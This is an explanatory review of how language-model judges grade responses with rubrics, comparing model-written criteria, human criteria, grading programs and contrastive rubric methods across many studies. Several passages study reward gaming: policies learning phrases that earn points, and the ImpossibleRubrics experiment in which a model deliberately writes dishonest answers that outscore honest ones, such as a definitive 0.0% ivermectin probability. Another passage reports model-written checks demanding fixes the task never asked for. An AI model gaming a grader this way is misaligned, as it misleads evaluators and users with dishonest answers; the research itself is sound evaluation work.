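One query asks when the Salvation Army was founded. Opus wrote a program that searches for the organisation's name, then for a sentence that mentions founding and either 1865 or 1878. Nobody had given Opus the answer, so the years came from its own knowledge or from five sample passages. The 1878 date is questionable, because that is when the organisation took its present name.

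The table shows agreement with the NIST assessors on three sets of queries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce):

| Method | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.613 | 0.483 | 0.653 |
| Programs by the open model GPT-OSS-120B | 0.486 | 0.393 | 0.344 |
| One program for all queries | 0.122 | 0.076 | −0.091 |
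| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 0.559 | 0.496 | 0.635 |

The programs Opus wrote did about as well as Sonnet, although the researchers had developed the method on the 2019 and 2020 queries. They did clearly worse than Sonnet on two collections of longer documents (0.392 against 0.482, and 0.508 against 0.679). Replacing Opus with a weaker model lowered agreement in all three years, and using one program for all queries was almost useless. Because the programs leave no judgment to the judge, the results depend heavily on the author model's knowledge of each query.

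The programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per query to write and almost nothing to run. Their main weakness is wording that the author didn't expect. For the query "what is cold bridging", one passage explained that anything in a wall that isn't insulation acts as a bridge for heat and cold. All three programs looked for phrases such as "thermal bridge", so they gave it a 0. The NIST assessor and Sonnet both gave it a 2. On the 2019 and 2020 queries, the programs gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that the assessors had given the highest. Giving 16 human-graded passages per query to Opus reduced that share to below 9%.

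Relevance to a search query is easier to reduce to rules than the quality of a long response. An earlier project, *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026), had models turn general criteria such as "cogency" into programs that chose between two responses. On arguments, the best of nine combinations of author model and tools reached 91% accuracy, about the same as GPT-5.5 judging without a rubric (90%). On health questions, the best reached only 53%, hardly better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 64%.

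The health result is unsurprising. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, a program can penalise a response that recommends amoxicillin without a warning. The criterion "Appropriately recommends urgent care" is much harder to program, because the program's author would have to foresee every situation that makes urgent care appropriate and every way of recommending it. Programs may also be easy to game, since a policy in training could learn to include the phrases that earn points without giving better advice. Dhole and colleagues raise this risk but did not test it.

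### When the judge's ability matters

The studies that seem to disagree about how much a judge's ability matters mostly gave their judges different amounts of the answer. In Lin's study, the judges had official answers for most questions, and frontier models graded no better than cheap ones. *QUBRIC* found a similar pattern in training. Zhang and colleagues trained the same policy with three different judges applying the same rubrics. Before training, the policy scored 68.6 on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. After training, it scored 71.9 with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 71.2 with the much larger Qwen3-235B and 70.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

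Judge ability mattered more when the rubric left more for the judge to decide. On *RubricBench*, where experts wrote the criteria from the prompt alone, GPT-4o-mini fell well short of the stronger judges. On the law exams, the sample solution and point scheme that helped GPT-5 made the newer GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders, so the choice of model mattered even with both documents. When Lin removed the official answers, reasoning effort began to matter on the same questions and responses. This is the strongest evidence for this explanation, because the other comparisons also differ in their tasks and judges.

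The type of criterion can't explain everything, because the judges in the studies that found no difference were all fairly capable. The smallest judge in *QUBRIC* was Qwen3-32B. Much weaker judges make mistakes even when a criterion contains the answer, as Xie and colleagues' 1.7B judge did with the fusion criterion.

Researchers could test how far an answer key can compensate for a weak judge by repeating Lin's removal test with judges from about 1B parameters upwards and having people grade the same answers. If the smallest judges do badly even with the official answer, better criteria alone won't make them reliable. If they do well with it and badly without it, the rubric author's main job is to supply correct answers.

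## How do criteria written by models compare with criteria written by people?

Even an author that knows the right answer has to decide what to grade a response on. People seem to be much better at this than models, at least on the hard pairs of responses in *RubricBench*. The table shows how often four of its seven judges picked the better response without a rubric, with their own criteria and with the experts' criteria:

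| Judge | No rubric | Own criteria | Human criteria | Gap between own and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

Without a rubric, two of the seven models did worse than guessing, probably because the worse response often looks better. Writing their own criteria helped all seven, but only DeepSeek gained more than 7 points. Every model scored 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with its own, and the gap was slightly larger for GPT-5.1 than for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

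More compute didn't improve accuracy either. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics per prompt and 46.8% when it sampled 32. Asking the models to refine their criteria changed accuracy by at most one point. With just two of the human criteria per prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.5%.

People also did badly with criteria written by a model. On a random sample of 100 pairs, two annotators were right 92% of the time with the human criteria and 61% with Gemini's. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same sample. This is the best evidence that the criteria cause most of the gap, since even careful human judges couldn't compensate for the flaws in Gemini's criteria.

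### How far the gap generalises

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts. The researchers kept a pair only if the prompt had several requirements, the worse response looked better, or judge models made at least two reasoning errors on it. Choosing pairs that models tend to get wrong lowers the models' scores. *Rubricon* (2026), a later method for generating and refining rubrics, beat the next-best method on these pairs by only 0.5 points, and it attributes the low accuracy of every method to the deliberately hard examples.

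The comparison also favours people in two ways. First, human preferences decided which response counted as better, so human criteria had an advantage wherever people and models disagree about what matters. Second, several experts worked on each set of human criteria, while the models had no such help. Two annotators wrote separate versions, a senior reviewer merged them, and the team tried some of the merged versions on other responses.

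The main limitation for pipelines with a strong author and a weak judge is that every model applied its own criteria. GPT-4o-mini, for example, never applied GPT-5.1's. The experiment in which human annotators applied Gemini's criteria gives a rough idea of how well a weak judge would do with a strong model's criteria, because a small judge is unlikely to do much better than careful people did. But that experiment used only 100 pairs, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way.

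### What models leave out

*RubricBench* compared criteria generated by five published methods with criteria written by people. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54–76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. CheckEval, which recovered the most human criteria, starts from general criteria that people chose.

*RubricBench* calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh. To count as a match, a criterion had to accept and reject practically the same responses as a human one, so a sensible criterion that was a little broader counted as a hallucination. Experts rechecked 200 of these decisions and agreed with 79%.

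The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of prompt. These are the results for Gemini-3-Flash:

| Kind of prompt | Share of pairs | Own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 8.8% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Science and maths | 23.8% | 65.2% | 84.4% |
| General chat | 36.5% | 54.4% | 82.1% |
| Coding | 23.9% | 59.0% | 88.2% |
| Safety | 7.0% | 25.3% | 91.3% |

The gap is smallest for instruction following, where prompts tend to state their requirements, and largest for safety, where the right response is often a refusal. But safety makes up so few of the pairs that it accounts for less than 5 of Gemini's 27 points.

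One of the coding prompts is the request for Java code that converts every SQL query into a MongoDB query. One response converted some queries by matching text patterns but claimed to handle all of them. The other said that a complete converter wasn't feasible and offered code for a limited set of queries. The two rubrics asked for very different things:

| | Human criteria | Generated criteria |
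|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Says that covering all cases is unrealistic | Nothing |
| Scope | States which queries the code supports and which it doesn't | Covers all cases |
| Code | Works for the supported queries | Uses particular tools and a particular design pattern that the user never mentioned |

The human criteria favour the second response. The generated criteria reward the first for its false claim and reject the second as incomplete. A judge that applied them perfectly would still choose the wrong response, because the author took an impossible request at face value. (*RubricBench* describes the responses to this prompt differently where it discusses judging errors, so it may have used more than one pair.)

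In another case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human criteria require the response to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The generated criteria check the arithmetic, so they reward a response that assumes 3% and penalise one that asks. The human criteria are more debatable here, because they rule out any calculation from guessed figures, and many users might prefer an estimate with a clearly stated assumption.

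In the safety example, a user asks for a fetishistic description of a real celebrity. The experts required a brief, respectful refusal, while the generated criteria required the details the user had asked for. The criteria may not be the original cause of this kind of error, though, because DeepSeek was right on only 33.8% of the safety pairs even without a rubric. With its own criteria, it was right on 31.3%.

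A reference answer could prevent some of these mistakes, but none of the models in *RubricBench* were given one. A model given a good response explaining why the SQL request was infeasible could turn that explanation into a criterion. This may partly explain why, in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, the criteria o3-mini wrote from reference answers trained a policy as well as physicians' criteria did.

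### Rubrics that reward dishonest answers

A larger study tested whether generated rubrics reward false claims on questions that nobody can answer honestly as asked. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built 169 tasks in which the question demands a conclusion that the supplied documents don't support. The honest response is to say so. They tested each rubric author in four steps:

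1. The author reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric worth 100 points.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one written in advance.
4. Opus 5 checks the first answer against a list of claims that the documents do and don't support.

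The attack succeeds if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. Most of the rubric writers are stronger than Haiku, so this test is closer to a typical pipeline than *RubricBench* is.

One task requires a single definitive probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave 20 points for answering 0.0% on prevention, on the grounds that there were no trials, and 15 points for not hedging. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer, explaining that the documents give no such probability, scored 36.

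Across 150 tasks and eleven rubric authors, the attack's success rate ranged from 8% with rubrics by Opus 5 to 26% with rubrics by GPT-5.4-mini. The attack generally succeeded less often against rubrics by stronger authors, whereas in *RubricBench* the gap hardly depended on the model.

The attack's success rate also varied a lot depending on why a question was unanswerable. When three older Claude models wrote the rubrics, the attack succeeded on 52–60% of tasks with too little evidence, 16–24% of tasks with conflicting sources, and none with a false premise. It succeeded on 0–16% of requests for an impossibly complete list, which most resemble the SQL request. So models don't always overlook an impossible request, and they seem to have the most trouble when evidence is missing.

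A reminder to reward answers that are faithful to the evidence helped somewhat. On 45 of the hardest tasks, it cut the success rate from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5. Only Sonnet's improvement was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

Specific criteria may help the attacker. With a generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers, the attack had a success rate of 64% on the hard tasks. The rate was at least as high for rubrics by seven of the eleven authors. Qin and colleagues suggest that the attacker can learn from a detailed rubric exactly which false claim to make. The rate was zero for rubrics built from the list of supported claims, but this comparison is partly circular because the final check used the same list.

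The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which model does the final check. For the same 45 answers to rubrics written by Opus 5, the measured attack success rate was 33% when Opus 5 did the check, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The results were also much better when nobody was trying to exploit the rubric. Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric, and the judge scored them with a rubric by Opus. The top-scoring answer was honest on every task except the five (28%) where all the answers were dishonest. Choosing at random would have picked a dishonest answer 44% of the time. So a flawed rubric can still improve the choice between ordinary responses. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, but Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy.

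### Demanding too much

Models also add requirements that aren't part of the task. In the security-report experiments by Asgari and colleagues, six hand-written checks per environment passed 95.8% of the correct reports, while twelve written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4.2%. Both sets rejected every flawed report. Many of Opus's checks required advice on how to fix a problem, although the task was only to report it.

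This experiment did pair a strong author with weaker judges. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus passed 96–100% of the correct reports when they used the hand-written checks and 0–4% when they used the checks Opus wrote, so the choice of judge barely mattered. However, all three judges are Claude models.

The comparison is unfair to Opus in one respect, because whoever wrote the manual checks knew which flaws the researchers had planted, while Opus saw only a description of each system. The manual checks also caught none of the omissions that their writer hadn't planned for. Opus could write usable checks once it knew what standard to apply. After it saw 36 reports marked pass or fail and revised its checks once, the revised checks passed 81–83% of the correct reports.

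The criteria in *RubricBench* show a milder version of the same problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary and how rigid each criterion was. It judged 17.9% of the generated criteria irrelevant to the request, compared with 10.1% of the human ones, and gave the highest rigidity rating to 12.8% of the generated criteria and 7.7% of the human ones. The average ratings were close, so most generated criteria were about as reasonable as the human ones. But rigidity was less correlated with necessity in the generated criteria (0.133) than in the human ones (0.306).

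### Knowing what matters most

Models can often generate the criteria that experts use without identifying which ones matter. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, studied reviews of legal and financial documents, for which senior professionals had written rubrics of 58 to 73 criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the documents in several ways, for example clause by clause, and wrote 336 to 478 criteria per task. These covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. The criteria from a single request covered about 78%.

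Coverage here is far higher than in *RubricBench*, partly because the model had the source documents and the standard for a match was looser. GPT-5.6 Sol also decided what counted as a match, and no human checked its decisions.

Cutting the list down was difficult. Sixty well-chosen criteria could have reached the full 87.6% coverage, but the automatic method's top 60 covered only 34.9%. That method ranks a criterion higher if it resembles others in the pool, so it favours points that the model repeated and probably selects many near-duplicates. A better method would surely narrow the gap. Asking the model to remove weak criteria may not help, since doing so made the set worse in a separate comparison. The final test covered only four tasks, so the exact figures could easily change.

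Priorities are especially hard to infer when they depend on what someone wants to teach. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) replaced human rubrics for short school answers with generated ones, and grading often became less accurate. In one dataset, the human criteria were how many scientific questions a student had asked and whether the questions varied. The generated criteria were depth of understanding and the presence of particular biological concepts. These would be sensible criteria for a biology answer, but the teachers had set the exercise for a different purpose.

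### Length, detail and transfer between models

Generated rubrics tend to be longer than human ones. Most human rubrics in *RubricBench* have four to six criteria, while three of the five automatic methods average 13 to 15. The other two average 4.4 and 6.3, so length depends partly on how developers set up the model that writes the rubric. According to Asgari and colleagues, *Can LLMs write reliable rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that generated rubrics for reproducing experiments were longer and more finely divided than human ones, and produced higher scores.

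The scoring rule can explain the apparent conflict between the higher scores and the tiny pass rates in the security experiments. If a response has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, it scores 90% on average. If it must meet all ten to pass, it has only a 35% chance of passing, assuming the criteria are independent.

Generated criteria may also work less well when a different model applies them. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had models write evaluation criteria and apply them. The models used their own criteria consistently, but the results held up less well across models, with GPT-4o doing better than Llama. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that writing one rubric and using it with every model is flawed.

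That conclusion is too broad, because RocketEval's small judges came from several model families and most of them improved with checklists written by GPT-4o. The kind of criterion probably matters too. Two models can disagree more easily about whether a response is coherent than about whether it arrives at 375 MPa. Developers who combine an author and a judge from different families therefore have an extra reason to state the required content in the criteria.

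## Does comparing a better and a worse response produce better criteria?

A model that writes criteria from the prompt alone tends to describe a good response in general terms, such as clear, complete and relevant. Both responses in a pair can meet these criteria, which then don't help a judge choose between them. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap between generated and human criteria on *RubricBench* to this problem. One remedy, contrastive rubric generation, is to show the model a better and a worse response to the same prompt and ask what separates them.

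### From two responses to a list of criteria

Take the bicarbonate question again, with the same two invented responses. Response A calculates a deficit of 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it within four hours. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no formula. Suppose a clinician has marked B as better. In the method that Liu and colleagues use for *OpenRubrics*, the author model works in three steps:

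1. It extracts the explicit requirements from the prompt. Here there is only one, which is to state how much bicarbonate the patient should receive in the first four hours.
2. It lists the differences that make the preferred response better. B gives about a fifth of the deficit where A gives all of it, and B explains the danger of overcorrection.
3. It turns each difference into a criterion that can apply to other responses, and removes details that fit only this pair.

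The result of the third step depends on how much factual detail the developers allow. The differences might become:

| Difference | General criterion | Specific criterion |
|---|---|---|
| B recommends 150 mEq, A recommends 780 | Adjusts its recommendation to the risks | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours |
| B explains why the dose is partial | Gives reasons for cautious advice | Explains that the first dose is partial, to avoid overcorrection |

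With only the two specific criteria, B scores 1 and A scores 0. With GPT-4o's criteria, which were written from a reference answer, they score 0.57 and 0.43. The formula criterion, which GPT-4o called essential, is missing because only the worse response showed the formula. Dropping it makes the rubric much better at separating these two responses but less complete, since a response with the right dose and a wrong calculation would get full marks.

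### What the methods compare

*OpenRubrics* takes its pairs from existing preference data. GPT-4.1-mini compares the responses in each pair and writes criteria, which are then used to train a small model to write criteria from the prompt alone. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang and colleagues compare a strong teacher's response with one from the policy they are about to train, and look for content that appears only in the teacher's response.

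*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before the comparison. A model first profiles each response separately on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as accuracy or format. Each finding must include a verdict, a quotation from the response and the requirement it relates to. In a second call, a model writes the fewest criteria that account for the differences between the profiles.

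In one of the paper's cases, a user wants a C++ function called int_to_mini_romank. One response uses that name, and the other leaves off the final k. Without a rubric, a Qwen3-8B judge mistook the correct name for a typo and chose the wrong response. Criteria written in one step covered the range of numbers and the syntax, so both responses passed. The criteria based on profiles required the exact name, and the judge chose correctly.

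*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives criteria from flawed candidate responses instead of a labelled pair. *OpenRubrics* compares policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B with this method and with its own. On WildBench, the score rose from 48.7 to 50.5 with the candidate-based checklists and to 53.6 with *OpenRubrics*. On IFEval, it rose from 77.3 to 78.6 with the checklists and to 79.5 with *OpenRubrics*. The comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't show how much either method gained from looking at responses.

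*Support Vector Rubrics* adds invented responses that look plausible but are worse, and learns from preference data which criteria matter. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single prompt and makes its own pairs. The table shows each method's main result beside the closest available baseline. All figures are accuracy on pairs, except those for *QUBRIC*, which are the trained policy's scores.

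| Method | Judge | Test | Baseline | Score with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenRubrics* | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Average of ten test sets | 57.7 (untrained author and judge) | 70.1 |
| *CDRRM* | Qwen3-8B | Average of RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB | 79.0 (no profiles) | 85.8 |
| *QUBRIC* | Qwen3-235B, during training | Hard prompts from ArenaHard | 71.1 (teacher's response only) | 76.5 |
| *Support Vector Rubrics* | GPT-OSS-120B | *RubricBench* | 59.0 (prompt only) | 82.8 |
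| *Rubrics on Trial* | GPT-4.1-mini | Average of nine test sets | 71.1 (prompt only) | 79.2 |

The baselines differ too much to rank the methods by these gains. The *OpenRubrics* gain combines contrast with filtering and with fine-tuning both models, and no experiment separates their effects. When Yang and colleagues tested the trained *OpenRubrics* rubric author, it averaged 67.0, below the 71.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing from the prompt alone. This suggests that learning from contrastive criteria can't make up for a weak author. It doesn't show that contrast failed, because DeepSeek is a far larger model.

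*QUBRIC* has the most informative baseline, because the writer of the baseline criteria already had a strong response that served much like a reference answer. Before training, the policy scored 71.0 on the hard prompts and 51.6 on creative writing. Training on criteria written from the teacher's response alone raised these scores to only 71.1 and 53.9, while training on contrastive criteria raised them to 76.5 and 58.9. On two other benchmarks, IFEval and MultiChallenge, scores under the two kinds of criteria differed by less than half a point. Contrast may therefore matter more for the overall quality of a response than for following stated instructions, although this is only one comparison.

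The *CDRRM* result needs more caution because the rubric writer, another Qwen3-8B, is given both responses that the judge will compare and can write criteria that target a flaw in one of them. For an executive summary that broke off mid-sentence, the first criterion was that the summary must not be cut off. This is close to giving the judge a verdict, as GPT-4o's analysis did in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. The method also requires a new rubric for every pair, which removes the saving from writing one rubric per prompt.

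The order of the responses may also be a problem. The prompt for writing criteria names Response A as the expected winner, and A is the preferred response in all four published cases. If the training and test pairs also kept that order, the author could tell which response to favour from its position alone.

### Learning which criteria decide

Sun and colleagues let past preferences determine how much each criterion counts. GPT-OSS-120B looks at pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and writes two to six criteria per pair that the preferred response meets better. Merging and pruning leave a bank of about 1,000 criteria. To compare responses a and b to a prompt x, the system calculates

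F = Σ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the judge's verdict on criterion i, from −1.25 (b is clearly better) to 1.25 (a is clearly better). The weight wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to this prompt. A small network estimates αᵢ(x) from the words in the prompt. If F is positive, a wins. Training adjusts both wᵢ and αᵢ(x) so that preferred responses win by a clear margin.

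The system then focuses on pairs it got wrong or only just got right. For each one, GPT-OSS-120B writes a response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one, and new criteria come from comparing the two. (The method is named after support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it.) When the system grades a new pair, it chooses six criteria based only on the prompt, before the judge sees any responses.

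Its 82.8% on *RubricBench* almost equals the 83.1% that the same judge scored with human criteria. The bank also worked for judges that played no part in its training. GPT-4o-mini improved from 51.8% with its own criteria to 80.3%. Removing parts of the system shows where the accuracy comes from:

| Version | Accuracy on *RubricBench* |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 82.8% |
| Only one criterion per prompt | 81.5% |
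| No invented responses | 79.0% |
| No concentration on close pairs | 77.6% |
| Author describes a good response instead of contrasting two | 73.5% |
| Equal weights for the six criteria | 64.3% |

Comparing a better and a worse response contributes 9.3 points, while the learned weights contribute 18.5. The right single criterion is almost as good as six. Consistent with this, *CDRRM* found that randomly deleting a few criteria from each rubric in the *OpenRubrics* training data changed accuracy by at most 0.42 points.

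However, the bank may not have learned what human experts look for. Science, maths and coding make up nearly half of *RubricBench*, but criteria specific to those subjects accounted for only 34 of 45,693 selections. The system still scored over 82% on the pairs in these subjects, so it must have relied almost entirely on general criteria, which can't establish whether a particular program works or a particular calculation is right.

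The errors also suggest that the learned criteria and the human ones assess different qualities. Both were right on 798 of the 1,147 pairs and both were wrong on 42. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect about 789 and 33. Two methods that assess the same qualities should get many of the same pairs wrong, but these two shared only slightly more errors than they would by chance.

The gain also nearly disappears on other benchmarks. Across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, the judge averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 87.2% with the learned criteria. A learned bias against long responses could explain the *RubricBench* result, since the worse response there is often longer. But that bias should also have helped on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, and the judge gained only 2.1 points on those. So the 82.8% is hard to interpret,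 and someone should reproduce it before developers rely on it.

### Making pairs from a single prompt

Yang and colleagues use neither human preferences nor existing responses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash begins with an empty rubric and proposes criteria over up to ten rounds. It tests each proposal on two pairs of its own responses:

- It writes a response that meets the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does.
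- It writes the best response it can that violates the criterion, then edits that one so that it meets the criterion.

The same model compares the responses in each pair. A criterion stays only if the version that meets it wins both times.

The second pair is meant to catch unnecessary criteria. Suppose the question is which of four numbers is prime, and the proposed criterion requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. Editing a two-step response to violate this criterion may remove the whole explanation, which makes the original better. But a response written from scratch can explain in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that explanation into two steps doesn't improve it, so the criterion fails the test.

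Ideally, developers would train a policy on each version of a rubric and see which policy turned out best, but that costs too much. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, comparing responses that satisfy each rubric ranks the rubrics in the same order. The main assumption is that training makes the policy satisfy every criterion and otherwise changes it as little as possible. This is optimistic, because real policies can also learn to satisfy criteria in ways that make their responses worse.

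The approach does seem to expose bad criteria. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to good rubrics and asked DeepSeek which version was better. On HealthBench, DeepSeek chose correctly 40% of the time when it compared the text of the rubrics and 91% when it compared responses written to satisfy them. On *RubricBench*, the figures were 72% and 84%.

The full method raised average accuracy by 8.2 points over criteria written from the prompt alone. When DeepSeek compared the rubrics' text instead of responses, the gain was only 3.2 points, so most of the benefit came from looking at responses. The gain also depended on the judge. On JudgeBench, the gain was 11.5 points with GPT-4.1-mini but 3.1 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was already much more accurate with the simpler rubrics.

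### What a comparison misses

If both bicarbonate responses had recommended the 780 mEq overdose, the rubric writer would have found no difference in dose and written no criterion about it, and the better-explained response would have won. Comparing more responses helps only if at least one of them avoids the error. The invented responses in *Support Vector Rubrics* don't solve this, because the rubric writer makes them worse than the preferred response and never looks for mistakes in the preferred response.

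A wrong label does more damage. If the clinician had preferred Response A by mistake, the criteria might have required the formula and the full 780 mEq. *OpenRubrics* and *CDRRM* discard rubrics that don't lead a judge to the original label. If that label were wrong, this check would keep the harmful rubric and discard a correct one.

The labels also don't always come from humans. In *OpenRubrics*, two reward models (models trained to predict preferences) ranked the responses to the science and medical prompts. Any bias in those models can end up in the criteria, where it looks like a deliberate standard. *OpenRubrics* acknowledges this risk.

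Human preferences can produce narrow criteria too. Of the 159 coding criteria that Sun and colleagues' system kept, 118 were about format, such as whether the code appeared in a marked block. In another case, a user wanted a personal statement polished, and the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the revised text because none of them checked whether the response had done what the user asked.

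Length and formatting can therefore be mistaken for quality. Yang and colleagues give an example with one criterion for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer that meets both style criteria scores 2/3, while the correct answer, Canberra, scores 1/3.

RM-Bench measures this weakness. The better response has the more elaborate style in its easy pairs, and the worse response has it in the hard pairs. Without a rubric, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 93.9% on the easy pairs to 81.8% on the hard ones. With Sun and colleagues' criteria, it fell from 96.2% to 83.9%. The criteria raised accuracy by about two points on both kinds of pairs but did not make the judge less sensitive to style.

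Trained policies show the same problem. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judges responses against those of a fixed competitor, reports win rates with and without a correction for length. Training Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics from *Rubrics on Trial* raised its win rate by 19.3 points without the correction and 9.5 with it. With *OpenRubrics*, the gains were 13.5 and 5.1 points. However, the newer Qwen3-4B gained about the same with and without the correction.

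Criteria based on a policy's current failures also become less useful as the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues write their criteria before training and don't update them. Suppose the policy initially meets a criterion in 35% of its responses and writes eight responses per prompt. The chance that some of the eight pass and others fail is 1 − 0.35⁸ − 0.65⁸, or about 97%. Once the policy meets the criterion 95% of the time, the chance drops to 34%. In the other 66% of cases, every response gets the same mark on the criterion, so the policy learns nothing from it. The policy may also develop new failures that no criterion covers. Developers can draw new pairs as training proceeds, and *EvoLM* uses responses from earlier checkpoints.

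### Is the preference label the extra information?

A model that writes a rubric from a labelled pair gets two real responses to the prompt and a label showing which one someone preferred. The label is privileged information, like a reference answer, though it contains far less. If the label accounts for most of the gain, contrastive methods work mainly by passing on the labeller's judgment.

*Rubrics on Trial* shows that labels aren't essential. DeepSeek wrote the rubrics with no outside information about which responses were better, and accuracy still rose by 8.2 points. The knowledge must already have been in DeepSeek, which applied it better when comparing concrete responses than when describing a good response in the abstract. The method therefore can't correct false information that DeepSeek has learned. If DeepSeek had learned that 780 mEq was the right dose, a criterion requiring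 that dose would probably win both comparisons.

*QUBRIC* labels the teacher's response as better than the policy's by assumption. The rubric writer saw the teacher's response in both versions of the experiment, so the extra 5.4 points on hard prompts came from also seeing the policy's response. That response shows what the policy currently gets wrong, which helps in choosing what to reward but adds no information about what is correct.

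Labels probably matter much more in *Support Vector Rubrics*. When the rubric author described good responses instead of contrasting pairs, the system still scored 73.5%, which is 14.5 points above criteria written from the prompt alone. That version also used weights fitted to about 35,000 human preferences. The bank of criteria may work rather like the RewardBench guidelines that Gemini Pro wrote from past ratings, by giving the judge information about what people tend to prefer.

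*CDRRM* tried to keep labels out of the comparison by telling the rubric author to rely only on the two profiles, but still used labels to choose which rubrics to keep as training data. Accuracy reached 85.6% after the rubric author was trained on 1,000 examples and only 86.0% after 12,000, so it had probably learned a way of writing criteria rather than many new facts.

A direct test would give the same model the same pairs of responses with correct labels showing which is better, with no labels, and with the labels swapped. If the model wrote equally good criteria without labels, the benefit would come from seeing the responses. If swapped labels led it to write convincing criteria in favour of the worse responses, the quality of its rubrics would depend on whoever labelled the pairs.

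## What happens to the grades when the rubric author is wrong?

A wrong dose in the bicarbonate rubric would make every judge that follows it mark down the correct response. Developers often add more judges when grading is unreliable, but that can't correct a shared rubric error like this one, because the extra judges follow the same rubric.

### A simple model of shared errors

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and can be wrong for two reasons:

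score error = rubric error + judge error

On a given response, every judge that uses the rubric has the same rubric error, but each makes its own judge error. Let σ_R and σ_J be the standard deviations of the two errors. If the errors are random and unrelated, the average score from m judges has an error variance of

σ_R² + σ_J²/m

Adding judges shrinks only the judge term. A developer could instead ask k authors to write separate rubrics and give each rubric its own judge. If the authors' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

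σ_R² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k + σ_J²/k

The table uses invented values, σ_R = 0.10 and σ_J = 0.05, purely as an illustration:

| Arrangement | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| One author, one judge | 0.112 |
| One author, six judges | 0.102 |
| Three authors with unrelated errors, one judge each | 0.065 |
| Three authors whose errors correlate at 0.6, one judge each | 0.090 |

When the rubric author is wrong, using six judges is barely better than using one. Using three rubric authors helps a lot if they make different mistakes, but much less if they tend to make the same ones.

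Under this model, judges can agree closely and still be wrong. With these values, the difference between two judges' scores has a standard deviation of 0.07, less than the 0.112 for each judge's own error. Comparing the judges measures σ_J but not σ_R. In the exam study, Lin found average disagreements of 0.021 between judges from the same family and 0.039 between families. Those disagreements are small, but the reason to trust the grades is that most of the rubrics contained official answers.

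How much harm a rubric error does depends on how developers use the scores. A criterion that wrongly fails every response to a prompt lowers all the scores equally, so it makes the pass rate wrong but doesn't change the ranking. A criterion that wrongly fails only some responses changes the ranking, and in reinforcement learning it teaches the policy to do something unnecessary. Random rubric errors partly cancel out over many prompts, but not if the author makes the same kind of mistake on every prompt.

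### Judges that agree on the wrong verdict

Asgari and colleagues changed the rubric and the judge separately, which comes close to measuring the errors from each directly. They used 12 simulated cloud systems, each with two correct reports and four flawed ones. The flawed reports missed a problem, invented one, attributed one to the wrong part of the system or exaggerated how much harm one could do.

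In one system, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and nothing recorded who had read them. A correct report only had to describe these two problems. Opus's twelve criteria also included recommending an end to public access, pointing out missing safeguards against deletion, and mentioning that a second storage account had no logging. Correct reports failed because of these extra criteria.

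Asgari and colleagues also tried three ways of applying the same criteria, with Sonnet as the judge. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed:

| How the judge applied the criteria | Six hand-written criteria | Twelve criteria by Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
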